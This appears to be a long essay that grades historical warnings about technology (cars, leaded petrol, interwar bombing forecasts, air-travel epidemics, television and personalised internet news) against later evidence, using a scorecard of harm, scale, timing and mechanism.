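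The predicted deaths did occur. Britain recorded 4,886 road deaths in 1926, the first year of national figures, and 7,985 in 1966, the worst peacetime year. The warning therefore gets a clear match on harm but only a partial match on mechanism, since speed and careless driving did kill people, but most drivers were no longer rich. Between those two years, the number of vehicles rose nearly eightfold, from about 1.7 million to 13.3 million, so total deaths rose even though deaths per thousand vehicles fell from about 2.9 to 0.6. Someone who blamed a few rich, arrogant drivers would have expected the problem to fade as respectable families took up driving.

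Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, saw a political danger in the same resentment. In 1906 he said that nothing had done more than the automobile to "spread socialistic feeling" in the United States, because country people saw in it "the arrogance of wealth". This too was a claim about the present, but Wilson meant it as a warning.

The Socialist share of the presidential vote gives a rough test of Wilson's forecast. It rose from about 3% in 1908 to 6% in 1912, the year Wilson won, but was below 1% by 1928, when Americans owned more than 20 million cars. Votes are a poor measure of feeling, and the government's treatment of Socialists during the First World War hurt the party for reasons unrelated to cars. Still, if cars had kept spreading socialism as they multiplied, the party should have done much better in 1928. Wilson's mechanism needed cars to remain a luxury, and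 Henry Ford was about to make them cheap. His forecast misses on the harm, although its first link, that farmers resented rich motorists, was probably true. Wilson judged socialism a harm, but a socialist in 1906 would have called its spread a benefit.

### Leaded petrol as a control

A scorecard that never gave full marks would be suspect, so it helps to test it on a warning that most people now accept as correct, such as the one about leaded petrol. This example can't be used to estimate how often warnings succeed, because it is famous for having been right.

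In the early 1920s General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey in October 1924, and the following May the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether the fuel was safe to sell. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had been warning that lead from the exhaust would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that nobody could control the air of a whole city the way a factory can control its dust.

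Later evidence supports the warnings about leaded petrol. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States removed lead from petrol, the average level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Petrol doesn't account for all of the fall, because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during this period. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled studies of 1,333 children in several countries. Children with 10 micrograms per decilitre scored about 4 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, after adjusting for differences such as the mother's IQ and the quality of the home. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had been exposed to high lead levels in early childhood, mostly because of petrol. They had to reconstruct exposure for years without blood surveys, but even a much lower number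 would satisfy any sensible rule about scale.

| Entry | Complaints about rich motorists | Wilson, 1906 | Henderson, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm class | Road deaths: match | Spread of socialism: miss | Lead poisoning of the public: match |
| Scale | Not stated | Not stated | Nearly universal use of the fuel: match |
| Timing | Not stated | Already happening | Before the public noticed: match |
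| Mechanism | Recklessness of a wealthy few: partial match | Resentment of rich motorists: first link only | Slow exposure to lead from exhaust: match |

Even Henderson's forecast of the harm matches only on a slightly generous reading. A doctor in 1925 recognised lead poisoning by colic, palsy and death, but the damage that researchers later measured was mostly invisible in any one child. If the harm class were "visible lead poisoning in city streets", Henderson's forecast would probably be scored as a miss. "Injury from lead in people who merely live near traffic" seems closer to what he feared, and it is no broader than "road deaths".

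Graders should score the reassurances too. After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. But the committee had only a few months, and it warned that wider use over many years might give a different result and asked for further studies. Companies that profited from the additive then paid for most of the research over the next four decades. The committee was wrong if its report meant that leaded petrol was safe, but its wording was more careful than that, so a grader who scores its conclusion about a ban should also score its warning.

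## Scoring warnings about aviation

The British officials who planned for air attack between the wars left many numbers to check, unlike most people who complained about trains and cars. They were right, as Lana de Terzi had been, that aircraft would kill people in cities, but they expected about ten times as many deaths as occurred in Britain and were mostly wrong about how the attack would unfold. Aviation also prompted a warning about epidemics, whose mechanism looks wrong when summarized but partly right in the original texts.

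### Fifty casualties a ton

Richard Titmuss traced the bombing estimates in his official history of wartime social policy, published in 1950. According to its first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, or 16 casualties a ton. For London, where people lived closer together, the Air Staff calculated 52 casualties a ton for the sixteen night raids by aeroplanes in 1917–18 and 121 for the two daytime raids. In 1924 the Air Staff judged it "fair to assume" 50 casualties a ton in crowded areas, a third of them deaths.

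The evidence for this figure was weak. *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter, shows that the 1,088 casualties of the night raids included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 caught in a rush for a shelter. A disaster at one printing works accounted for another 123. The Air Staff divided the casualties by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5. Using the later tonnage and excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush lowers the rate to 38 per ton. A planner could fairly have counted those 158 people, since the guns would fire again in the next war, but there was no reason to expect such casualties to grow in proportion to the tonnage.

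By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton came from, but they kept multiplying it by rising estimates of the tonnage. The worst German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. In 1922 Lord Balfour spoke of 75 tons a day, and in 1934 the Air Staff expected up to 150. Its 1937 estimate was 644 tons a day. The Air Staff reached that number by assuming that Germany had 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day and that a third would attack France, then deducting for weather, defences and other losses.

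In the same year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, considered how to compensate civilian victims. It assumed a sixty-day attack that might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties a ton, those 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's 644. The estimate therefore depended on a guess about German bombers and on the casualties that about two dozen tons of bombs had caused in London twenty years earlier.

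It is debatable whether this was a forecast, because the committee wrote that casualties "might" reach these numbers, and planners have a duty to consider bad cases. But the Air Staff called its tonnage conservative, and the Ministry of Health used such estimates to calculate that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. Officials were treating the figures as close to what they expected, so a grader can reasonably score them as a forecast, as long as the scorecard records the "might".

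At the end of 1938 the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, because 42 tons had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later, still before the Second World War, it received better evidence, which covered almost the whole of the Spanish war. Over that period 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton, a rate that was almost exactly right for British cities. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments concerned saw this figure.

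### What happened in Britain

In London and other large cities, each ton of bombs dropped in 1940–41 caused 15 to 20 casualties, including four or five deaths, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history. Air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the whole war and seriously injured 86,000. In September 1940, when the mass raids on London began, bombs killed about 6,700 people, whereas the 1937 estimate implied 300,000 deaths a month.

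Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post by the historian Brett Holman, compares even gloomier official assumptions, from about 1938, with Britain's actual bombing casualties. Officials assumed that 3,500 tons of bombs would fall on the first day and 700 tons on each day after that, and that each ton would kill or seriously injure 48 people. This implies 168,000 deaths and serious injuries on the first day, more than bombing caused in Britain during the entire war, and over two million in sixty days. The post at one point calls the two million "fatalities", but on its own assumptions half of them would be wounded.

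The 1937 estimate was less wrong about the total weight of bombs than about how quickly they would fall and how many casualties each ton would cause. Germany dropped about 57,000 metric tons on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941, more than the 36,000 that the estimate implies. But this took about a year and a half instead of two months, and only about 8,200 tons fell on the London region. Each ton that hit a city caused only about a third of the casualties expected. Shelters and evacuation probably explain part of the lower casualties, but the Barcelona figures suggest that the assumed casualty rate was too high from the start.

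Officials also underestimated how many people the bombing would make homeless. Each ton of high explosive that fell on a built-up area drove about 115 people from their homes, 35 of them permanently, and by June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless. The government had estimated how many houses the country might lose, but it was unprepared for the number of people who would need somewhere to sleep. A scorecard that lists only the harms people forecast would miss this, so a grader should add a line for important harms that the forecasters neglected.

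### Gas, a knock-out blow and panic

The officials usually forecast that Germany would open the war with a massive attack on London, perhaps using gas, and that the public would panic so badly that the country could not go on fighting. Each of these claims needs a separate score.

Gas dominated the early preparations. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the Home Office's air raid department issued in 1935–36 dealt with it. In 1938 the department assumed for planning purposes that gas would make up a quarter of the bomb load, though it called the use of gas "problematical". Germany never dropped gas on Britain, so this part of the forecast scores as a miss. The quarter was a share of the tonnage, not a probability, so it can't be used in a log score. Precautions may have helped to make the forecast wrong. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in *ARP* (1938) that a good mask would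 protect its wearer in phosgene so concentrated that a single breath would probably kill anyone without one. An enemy who knew how many masks Britain had made would have had less reason to use gas.

The predicted knock-out blow also scores as a miss, because the mass attack came a year after the war began, lasted about eight months and did not make Britain surrender. Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through" was close enough to the truth, since bombers reached London night after night.

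Many people predicted that bombing would cause panic. In 1934 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million Londoners into the countryside. The police later asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control the exodus and prevent panic at the stations. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's casualty estimates, that meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions within six months.

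The officials' main evidence of panic was that as many as 300,000 people had sheltered in London's Underground on one night in February 1918. Jones (2015) writes in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* that Londoners in this period were frightened at first, because they had little warning and few defences, but then learned to cope. One woman wrote to her brother in October 1917 that she had "got past the stage of being nervous". Sheltering underground is also a sensible way to avoid bombs, so a fair matching rule for panic would require something more, such as uncontrolled flight or large numbers of people abandoning their work.

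By that rule there was no mass panic. *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss's chapter on morale, reports that workers who permanently lost their homes missed about six days of work on average. In some cities thousands of people walked into the country every night to sleep, but they missed no more work than people who stayed at home, unless bombs had seriously damaged their houses. Greater London lost about 914,000 people in the year to mid-1941, fewer than the 1.44 million it lost from mid-1939 to the end of that September, before any serious bombing. Many of the earlier group left under the government's evacuation scheme.

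The evidence on mental illness is less conclusive. Hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illnesses during the raids, and in a sample of over 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids. Titmuss also cites a fall in suicides, but this is weak evidence about bombing, because suicides fell in neutral Sweden and Switzerland during the First World War. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Jones, Woolven and colleagues, 2004) re-examined the question after other historians had argued that many cases went unreported. It found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably, but could not rule out that some distress appeared as physical complaints, such as indigestion without an ulcer. That would leave some doubt about the harm class, but a forecast of millions of people in acute panic would still be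 wrong.

### Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima

The bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 is the fair test of casualty forecasts for Britain. But many people in the 1930s claimed more broadly that bombers could destroy cities and break nations, and checking that claim in 1945 gives a different result. British bombers killed about 35,000 to 40,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943, most of them in a single firestorm, and close to a million fled the city. In March 1945 American aircraft dropped roughly 1,700 tons of bombs, nearly all incendiaries, on Tokyo in one night and killed at least 80,000 people. That is almost 50 deaths a ton before counting the wounded, so the Air Staff's figure of 50 casualties a ton would have been too low. At Hiroshima one bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

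| Part of the forecast | Britain, 1940–41 | All countries, to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm class: bombs kill many civilians in cities | Match | Match |
| Scale: 600,000 deaths in sixty days | Miss | Miss, though some raids exceeded 50 casualties a ton |
| Gas | Miss | Miss for large cities, though Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft in Ethiopia |
| Sudden knock-out blow | Miss | Disputed |
| Mass panic | Miss | Mass flight from Hamburg, but Germany fought on |

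The knock-out blow is disputed because two countries surrendered soon after devastating raids, but in neither case did bombers win a war by themselves at its start. The Netherlands gave up the day Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, but it was already losing on the ground. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima. By then it had been at war with the United States for more than three and a half years and the Soviet Union had just attacked it, and historians still argue about how much the atomic bombs contributed.

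The Home Office's rate of 50 casualties a ton was far too high as an average but possible in the worst cases, so it could have served as an upper limit. The Royal Air Force alone dropped over half a million tons of bombs on German cities. At 50 casualties a ton, that would have meant about 26 million casualties, roughly a third of the German population. Most estimates of how many people all Allied bombing killed in Germany fall between 350,000 and 600,000. Citing Tokyo to vindicate the rate would repeat the kind of mistake the Home Office made when it took the rate from Barcelona's worst few days.

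The mechanism also looks different by 1945. Fire caused most of the deaths in Hamburg and Tokyo, and Churchill had called incendiary bombs the most dangerous form of air attack in the speech where he predicted mass flight. The air raid department assumed that incendiaries would make up a quarter of the expected bomb load, the same share as gas. Hiroshima supports the fear that bombers could destroy a city in a day, but the officials did not anticipate a nuclear weapon in their calculations. Hiroshima can therefore count as a match for the harm they forecast, but not for the mechanism.

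The 1937 estimate therefore belongs in the British column, while a statement that no great city could survive the next war belongs in the wider column, along with an end date.

### H. G. Wells's airships

Wells (1908) imagined the bombing of cities before it had happened anywhere. He wrote the novel, *The War in the Air*, in 1907, four years before the Italian campaign in Libya, to which *The Blitz Companion* dates the start of modern aerial warfare. In the story, a German airship fleet wrecks New York, and then several thousand Asian airships enter the war. Panic destroys the world's credit, banks stop paying and factories close. Within two weeks nearly every city outside China is short of food and full of unemployed people, and civilisation soon collapses.

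A novel isn't necessarily a forecast, but this one makes a general argument about air war. Airships can destroy a city but cannot occupy or police it. They are also bad at fighting each other, so their commanders avoid battle and bomb towns instead. Even a beaten country can hide a few airships in woods and sheds and keep attacking. Air war is therefore "at once enormously destructive and entirely indecisive". Wells seems to have meant this seriously, since he also described wrecked food trains and famine riots in a non-fiction book of the same year, quoted in Airminded's *Quiet quitting H.G. Wells*.

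British officials feared a "knock-out blow", in which bombing would end a war almost at once, whereas Wells thought bombing would stop anyone from winning. Wells was closer to the truth about Britain in 1940–41. Hiroshima counts against him to the extent that the bomb brought about Japan's surrender.

In a preface to a new edition, Wells (1921) separated the main idea of his forecast from its account of how people would fly. The main idea, he wrote, was that war would spread from "fronts" to "areas", injure both sides and end in social destruction instead of victory. Since he wrote this after the First World War, a grader should check that he wasn't just keeping the parts that had held up. The 1908 text contains the whole argument, so the split is fair.

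The prediction that war would spread to whole areas is a clear match. The prediction about airships is a partial match. Zeppelins bombed Britain from January 1915, but aeroplanes killed 836 of the 1,413 people who died in air raids on the country during the First World War, and almost nobody used airships as bombers afterwards. The Japanese airmen who board enemy airships with swords and the worldwide collapse of credit and government are both misses. Major stock exchanges closed in the summer of 1914 because war on land was approaching, but the main economies kept working.

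Wells cited Russia, which he had recently visited, as evidence that modern war could destroy a society. He was right about Russia's condition, but defeat on land, hunger and revolution had caused it, with hardly any bombing, so the example counts at most as the right harm with the wrong mechanism. For another reprint, Wells (1941) proposed the epitaph "I told you so. You damned fools." By then bombs had killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, and he deserved credit for foreseeing such raids. But the larger part of his warning was that society would collapse, and British society had not.

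Wells also deserves more credit than the officials for the part he got right, because fewer people agreed with him. Holman argues that fear of bombs falling on civilians was not widespread before 1914. During the airship scares of 1909 and 1913, people worried about spying and damage to the navy. In the 1930s, nearly everyone expected cities to suffer, so an official who predicted this would score little better than a baseline drawn from other forecasts of the time.

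### Epidemics by air

Twenty-three governments signed a sanitary convention for air travel at The Hague on 12 April 1933, covering plague, cholera, yellow fever, typhus and smallpox. It took effect in August 1935, according to a Dutch treaty record, *International Sanitary Convention for Aerial Navigation* (1933). Its strictest rules were about yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry, but the diseases that later spread around the world by air, such as SARS and COVID-19, travelled in infected passengers. On this summary, the governments foresaw the harm but named the wrong mechanism.

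Quarantine rules for aviation did emphasize mosquitoes. According to an abstract in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Quarantine Laws and Regulations of the United States and International Treaties* (1942), every airfield in a yellow fever region had to be at a distance from towns, control mosquitoes and provide mosquito-proof housing for passengers and crew. Flights were to stop until such an airfield existed. Kuno (2020), in *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia*, traces the fear to a 1903 speech by the physician Patrick Manson, who warned that the Panama Canal would bring yellow fever to Asian cities, where a mosquito that could carry it was common and nobody was immune. By the mid-1920s, Africa had become the feared source, and concern was shifting from ships to aircraft.

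Nobody has documented yellow fever spreading within Asia, although infected travellers brought cases to China in 2016. *Mechanisms of Yellow Fever Transmission* reports that air travel did not enlarge the yellow fever zone. It suggests that old sailing ships were more dangerous than aircraft because the virus could circulate between passengers and mosquitoes on board during a two-month voyage. Kuno thinks decades of precautions are a neglected part of the explanation. These precautions were imperfect. The Public Health Service estimated that inspectors found at most a tenth of the mosquitoes that got into an aircraft, though it trusted spraying much more.

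Mosquitoes carried by aircraft did spread other diseases. After an air service began between the islands of French Polynesia, the yellow fever mosquito quickly infested many islands that had been free of it, and outbreaks of dengue followed. *Airport Malaria in Non-Endemic Areas* mentions a surge of cases in France in 1994, which led the authorities to warn airlines about importing mosquitoes. Both examples match the mechanism, but they were much smaller than a worldwide epidemic.

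The convention also covered passengers who seemed healthy. Travellers from an area with plague could be kept under surveillance for six days even if nobody on the aircraft was ill. The limit was five days for cholera and twelve for typhus. These are the incubation periods the convention gives for each disease, so its drafters were clearly thinking of people who might fall ill after landing. Travellers under surveillance were free to move about, but health officers at their destination would know they were coming and could examine them.

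Newspapers of the time explained the reasoning. *Disease and Air Travel*, an October 1933 article in a New Zealand newspaper, summarises a book by Arthur Massey, the medical officer of health for Coventry. Massey pointed out that passengers could now fly to Britain from distant infected countries within the incubation period of plague, cholera or yellow fever. On a ship, an outbreak would usually appear during the voyage, so he thought air passengers needed routine surveillance after landing. *Flying and Disease*, an August 1934 article on the convention, warned that a traveller could infect hundreds of people before showing symptoms. Its example, typhus, was a poor one because lice spread it, but the warning fits COVID-19 well.

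Sevilla (2018), in *Germs on a Plane*, describes how infected passengers can carry a disease between continents within hours, and finds that air travel helps spread SARS and H1N1 influenza. In early 2020 travellers carried COVID-19 around the world in the same way, often before they had symptoms. Sevilla's model also suggests that pneumonic plague would spread very little by air, so the drafters may have understood the route better than they understood which diseases would spread by it.

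If the harm class is "air travellers bring in an infection that then causes an epidemic", the warning matches. Restricting the class to the five listed diseases weakens the match but does not eliminate it, because in 2010 United Nations peacekeepers who had flown from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The United Nations' *International Sanitary Convention for Aerial Navigation, 1944* (1944), which revised the earlier convention, required governments to report outbreaks of any other disease judged likely to threaten other countries. That wording would cover SARS and COVID-19, but it is too broad to earn much credit as a forecast.

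The mechanism gets a partial match, and the log score depends on how closely the grader has read the rules. Suppose the baseline gives equal probability to mosquitoes and to infected passengers who pass the disease directly to other people. A grader who knows only about the yellow fever rules might estimate that the drafters gave passengers a 5% probability, which scores them 3.3 bits below the baseline. A grader who has also read the surveillance rules might estimate 30%, which scores them only 0.7 bits below. Even 30% may be too low, because strict rules can reflect how bad a disease would be as well as how likely it is to arrive. Manson had compared the deaths yellow fever could cause in Asia to those European diseases caused in the Americas after Columbus. Asia already had the mosquito, so a single infected passenger might have been enough to start an epidemic there.

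## Scoring warnings about television and the internet

Warnings about television and the internet are harder to grade than warnings about bombing or air travel, because people still argue about whether the harm occurred and, if it did, whether the technology caused it. Nobody disputes that bombs killed Londoners or that air travellers spread COVID-19. American voter turnout fell sharply after 1960, when nearly nine in ten households had a television. But the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and young adults vote less than their elders. A grader who credits everyone who warned that television would weaken democracy because turnout fell might be rewarding them partly for the effect of the lower voting age.

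The scorecard therefore needs an extra entry for whether the technology caused the harm. In a log score, this splits the harm score into two terms:

log P(harm caused by the technology) = log P(harm) + log P(technology caused it, given the harm)

Someone who was 90% sure that turnout would fall, and saw a 30% chance that television would be responsible if it did, gave the warning a probability of 27%. The mechanism can't be scored until we know whether television lowered turnout, because the effect it is meant to explain may not exist.

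Children who watch a lot of television tend to do worse at school, but they also tend to come from families whose children do worse anyway, so simple comparisons rarely show whether television is the cause. The most useful studies compare places that got television early with places that got it years later, often for reasons that had little to do with the people living there.

### What critics expected of television

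In 1950 Daniel Marsh, the president of Boston University, told graduating students that if the television craze continued with the present level of programmes, "we are destined to have a nation of morons". The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton had given a subtler warning in *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948). They feared that mass media would turn people's energies "from active participation into passive knowledge", and that citizens would follow the news so closely that they mistook knowing about a problem for doing something about it.

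Critics also complained that television made children passive, which was probably true if "passive" means sitting still. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a survey of 622 Boston children from 1950 and 1951. Children with a set at home spent over an hour less each day in active play than similar children without one. Whether sitting still damaged their minds or made them worse citizens is a separate question.

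### Voter turnout

A wartime ban on building stations, and then a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952, delayed television in much of the United States. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these delays to compare about 3,000 counties. Big, rich cities got stations first, which could have distorted the comparison. But a station's signal reached roughly 100 miles, so it also covered rural counties near large cities. Gentzkow could compare these with similar counties farther away.

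Turnout in midterm elections fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year a county had television. By 1970 the loss outside the South came to 5.6 points, about half of the total decline of 11 points. Other reasonable calculations put the loss between 4.1 and 9.5 points. Television may explain about a quarter of the decline in presidential elections, but that effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

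Gentzkow proposes that television lowered turnout because viewers gave up richer sources of political news. In the early 1950s, network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who planned to vote for the House of Representatives, those in counties with television were 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate. The switch to television would explain why turnout fell most in midterm elections, since newspapers covered local races and television mostly didn't.

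One test of this mechanism gave a mixed result. Stations whose areas contained many congressional districts had less time for each race, and midterm turnout fell further in those areas. But viewers there didn't know significantly less about their candidates than viewers elsewhere. Gentzkow concludes that the loss of information played an important role but that the data can't identify the mechanism conclusively.

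Lazarsfeld and Merton therefore match on the harm, at least in midterm elections, but probably miss on the mechanism. They expected people to know more and do less, but television viewers seem to have known less. Their warning also covered radio, which appears to have raised turnout in elections for governor during the 1930s. The optimists did worse, such as Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, who wrote in 1960 of an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", which misses on both turnout and knowledge.

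### Village life in Java

Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied civic life beyond voting by looking at clubs, savings groups and neighbourhood associations in over 600 villages in Java, where mountains block television signals in some villages but not in others nearby. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio combined, the village had about 7% fewer social groups (roughly a dozen fewer than the average of 179), and people said they trusted others less. Television and radio signals tend to be strong in the same places, so Olken couldn't separate their effects.

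Olken then checked whether villages with better reception governed themselves worse. All of them were building roads with public money and holding meetings to supervise the work. In villages with better reception, fewer people came to the meetings, but just as many spoke, and engineers who estimated each road's actual cost found no more theft. A forecast that television would reduce attendance at village meetings would match in Java, while a forecast that it would corrupt village government would miss, as far as road building can show. A grader who used the class "civic decline" would have to give both forecasts the same mark, because it covers both.

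### Test scores in America and Italy

*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) found no sign of the "nation of morons" that Marsh had warned about. It used 1965 test scores from more than 300,000 American students aged about 11, 14 and 17. In some places, the youngest students had grown up with television from birth, while the oldest had none before they were six. Comparing age groups within the same area removes the effect of any lasting differences between areas.

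Each extra year of television before school raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. If the effect builds up evenly, five years of preschool television could have lowered scores by at most 0.15 standard deviations, about two points on an IQ scale. The gains were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school and for those whose families spoke another language at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect depends on how educational a child's other activities would have been.

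Evidence from Italy is much less favourable to television. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built up in the early 1980s. Until 1991 it showed almost only light entertainment and films, while the state broadcaster gave more than half its airtime to news and education. In 1985 Mediaset's signal reached about half the population, and reception in a town often depended on the surrounding hills. Towns with early access had about three more years of Mediaset than the others.

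Durante and colleagues found that people who were under ten in 1985 and lived where the signal was stronger did worse on tests as adults. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy by about a fifth, though the literacy estimate is less certain. These people were also about 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Among 1.36 million military conscripts, a stronger signal raised the share with very low scores by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%.

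The two results can both be true, because the children watched different programmes and gave up different activities to do so. Marsh's forecast is scored as a miss, because he was talking about the programmes Americans were watching in 1950, and the American study covers children who grew up with those. The Italian results don't change that score, although they support a narrower version of his forecast, "a diet of pure entertainment makes children less able".

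Early access to Mediaset also raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about one percentage point in 1994, and the advantage lasted for five elections. There are at least two explanations for the effect on younger viewers. Durante and colleagues think that weaker skills and less interest in civic life made them more open to populist language. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes promoted particular values. Viewers over 55 seem to have grown attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. A forecaster who had predicted the effect on votes could be right about one generation's reasons and wrong about another's. The grader would also have to decide whether a vote for Berlusconi is a harm, which his supporters would deny. It is easier to agree that a fall in turnout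 is a harm, but turnout did not fall in the towns with early access.

### Personalised news

According to Quartz's review of forecasts from the 1990s, Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a "Daily Me", a newspaper made up of whatever interested its reader. Negroponte liked the idea, but other writers thought it would split the public into groups that no longer heard each other. They disagreed about how this would happen.

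In *Electronic Communities*, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson (1996) made a forecast that depends on what people want. They reasoned that anyone can pay attention to only a limited number of people, and that distance used to help decide who those people were. Once distance no longer matters, people can choose only others like themselves, and neighbours may end up with less in common than before. But if people prefer variety, the same network brings different groups together.

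Cass Sunstein (2001), in *Republic.com*, worried that readers would choose to avoid opposing views, and that like-minded people who talk mainly to each other would become more extreme. Eli Pariser (2011), in *The Filter Bubble*, blamed software that chooses what people see without their permission. He had noticed his conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends.

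Political division grew in the United States. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro report how warmly people rated the two main parties on a scale from 0 to 100. The average partisan rated their own party 27 points above the other in 1978 and 56 points above it in 2020. But the gap was already widening before most people were online. Of the other eleven wealthy countries in the study, five became more divided and six became less divided, although the internet spread in all of them.

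In 2017 the same three economists compared groups within the United States and found that polarisation had grown most among those least likely to use the internet, especially the elderly. This counts against the internet as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because older people watch a lot of cable news, and cable presenters may take their topics and tone from arguments online.

### Isolation or exposure

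Sunstein's and Pariser's warnings both depend on people online seeing only their own side, so a grader can check whether they do. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) measured the audiences of news sites that Americans visited. The average conservative visited sites whose audience was 60.6% conservative, compared with 53.1% for the average liberal. That gap of 7.5 points was smaller than the gap for national newspapers (10.4) or for co-workers (16.8).

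Those figures come from 2009, when most readers still chose their own sites. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) studied news on Facebook during the 2020 election, with data on 208 million American users. They found much more segregation, including many sources with an almost entirely conservative audience. So Pariser's first step, that people would see more of their own side, looks partly right for Facebook.

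The next step is that isolation makes people more hostile. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For about 23,000 users, Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third for three months around the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including dislike of the other party. In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People spent less time on the sites and saw more political content, but they did not become significantly more or less polarised. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both sites, had used emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the ordinary ranked feed may be more harmful than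 the one in the experiment.

More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or contempt for democracy, up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, this had shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on the 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching it off did not move people back, apparently because they had started following conservative activists and still followed them. Neither switch significantly changed dislike of the other party.

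A feed can affect political attitudes, but isolation from opposing views may be the wrong explanation. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that repeated messages from the other side. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative, while Democrats had barely changed. Petter Törnberg (2022) uses a computer model to argue that digital media drive hostility between political sides by exposing people to their opponents. In his account, digital media take people out of their local circles, where friends and neighbours disagree about different things, and into a national argument with two sides.

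Some evidence also counts against the rival account. Ro'ee Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other side, and those who saw more of that news came to dislike the other party slightly less. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from such outlets, as Pariser feared. Reading news from the other side may affect people differently from reading its insults.

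The grader can record a match for growing division in the United States. It is still unresolved whether personalised news caused that division, so the grader should not yet score the mechanism Sunstein and Pariser proposed.

### Clifford Stoll's essay

The astronomer Clifford Stoll came close to the rival account in 1995, when he wrote that there was "plenty of distrust and animosity between people who communicate perfectly well", a remark included in Elon University's database of early internet predictions. He is better known for his mistaken predictions in "The Internet? Bah!", an essay *Newsweek* published on 27 February 1995. The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015) calls the essay "breathtakingly off target".

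The essay contains both forecasts of how people would use the internet and warnings about how it would affect them, so the two need separate scores.

| Stoll's claim | His reason | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | None in the passage | Miss |
| People won't buy books or airline tickets online | No safe way to pay, and no salespeople | Miss |
| Visions of telecommuting workers are "baloney" | None in the passage | Miss |
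| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | None in the passage | Match, but an easy one |
| No network will change the way government works | None in the passage | Too vague to mark |
| The internet is full of unreliable information | It has no editors, reviewers or critics | Match |
| Online discussion brings harassment and anonymous threats | Anyone can post, cheaply and instantly | Match |
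| Networks isolate people from one another | Chat is a poor substitute for meeting friends | Unresolved |

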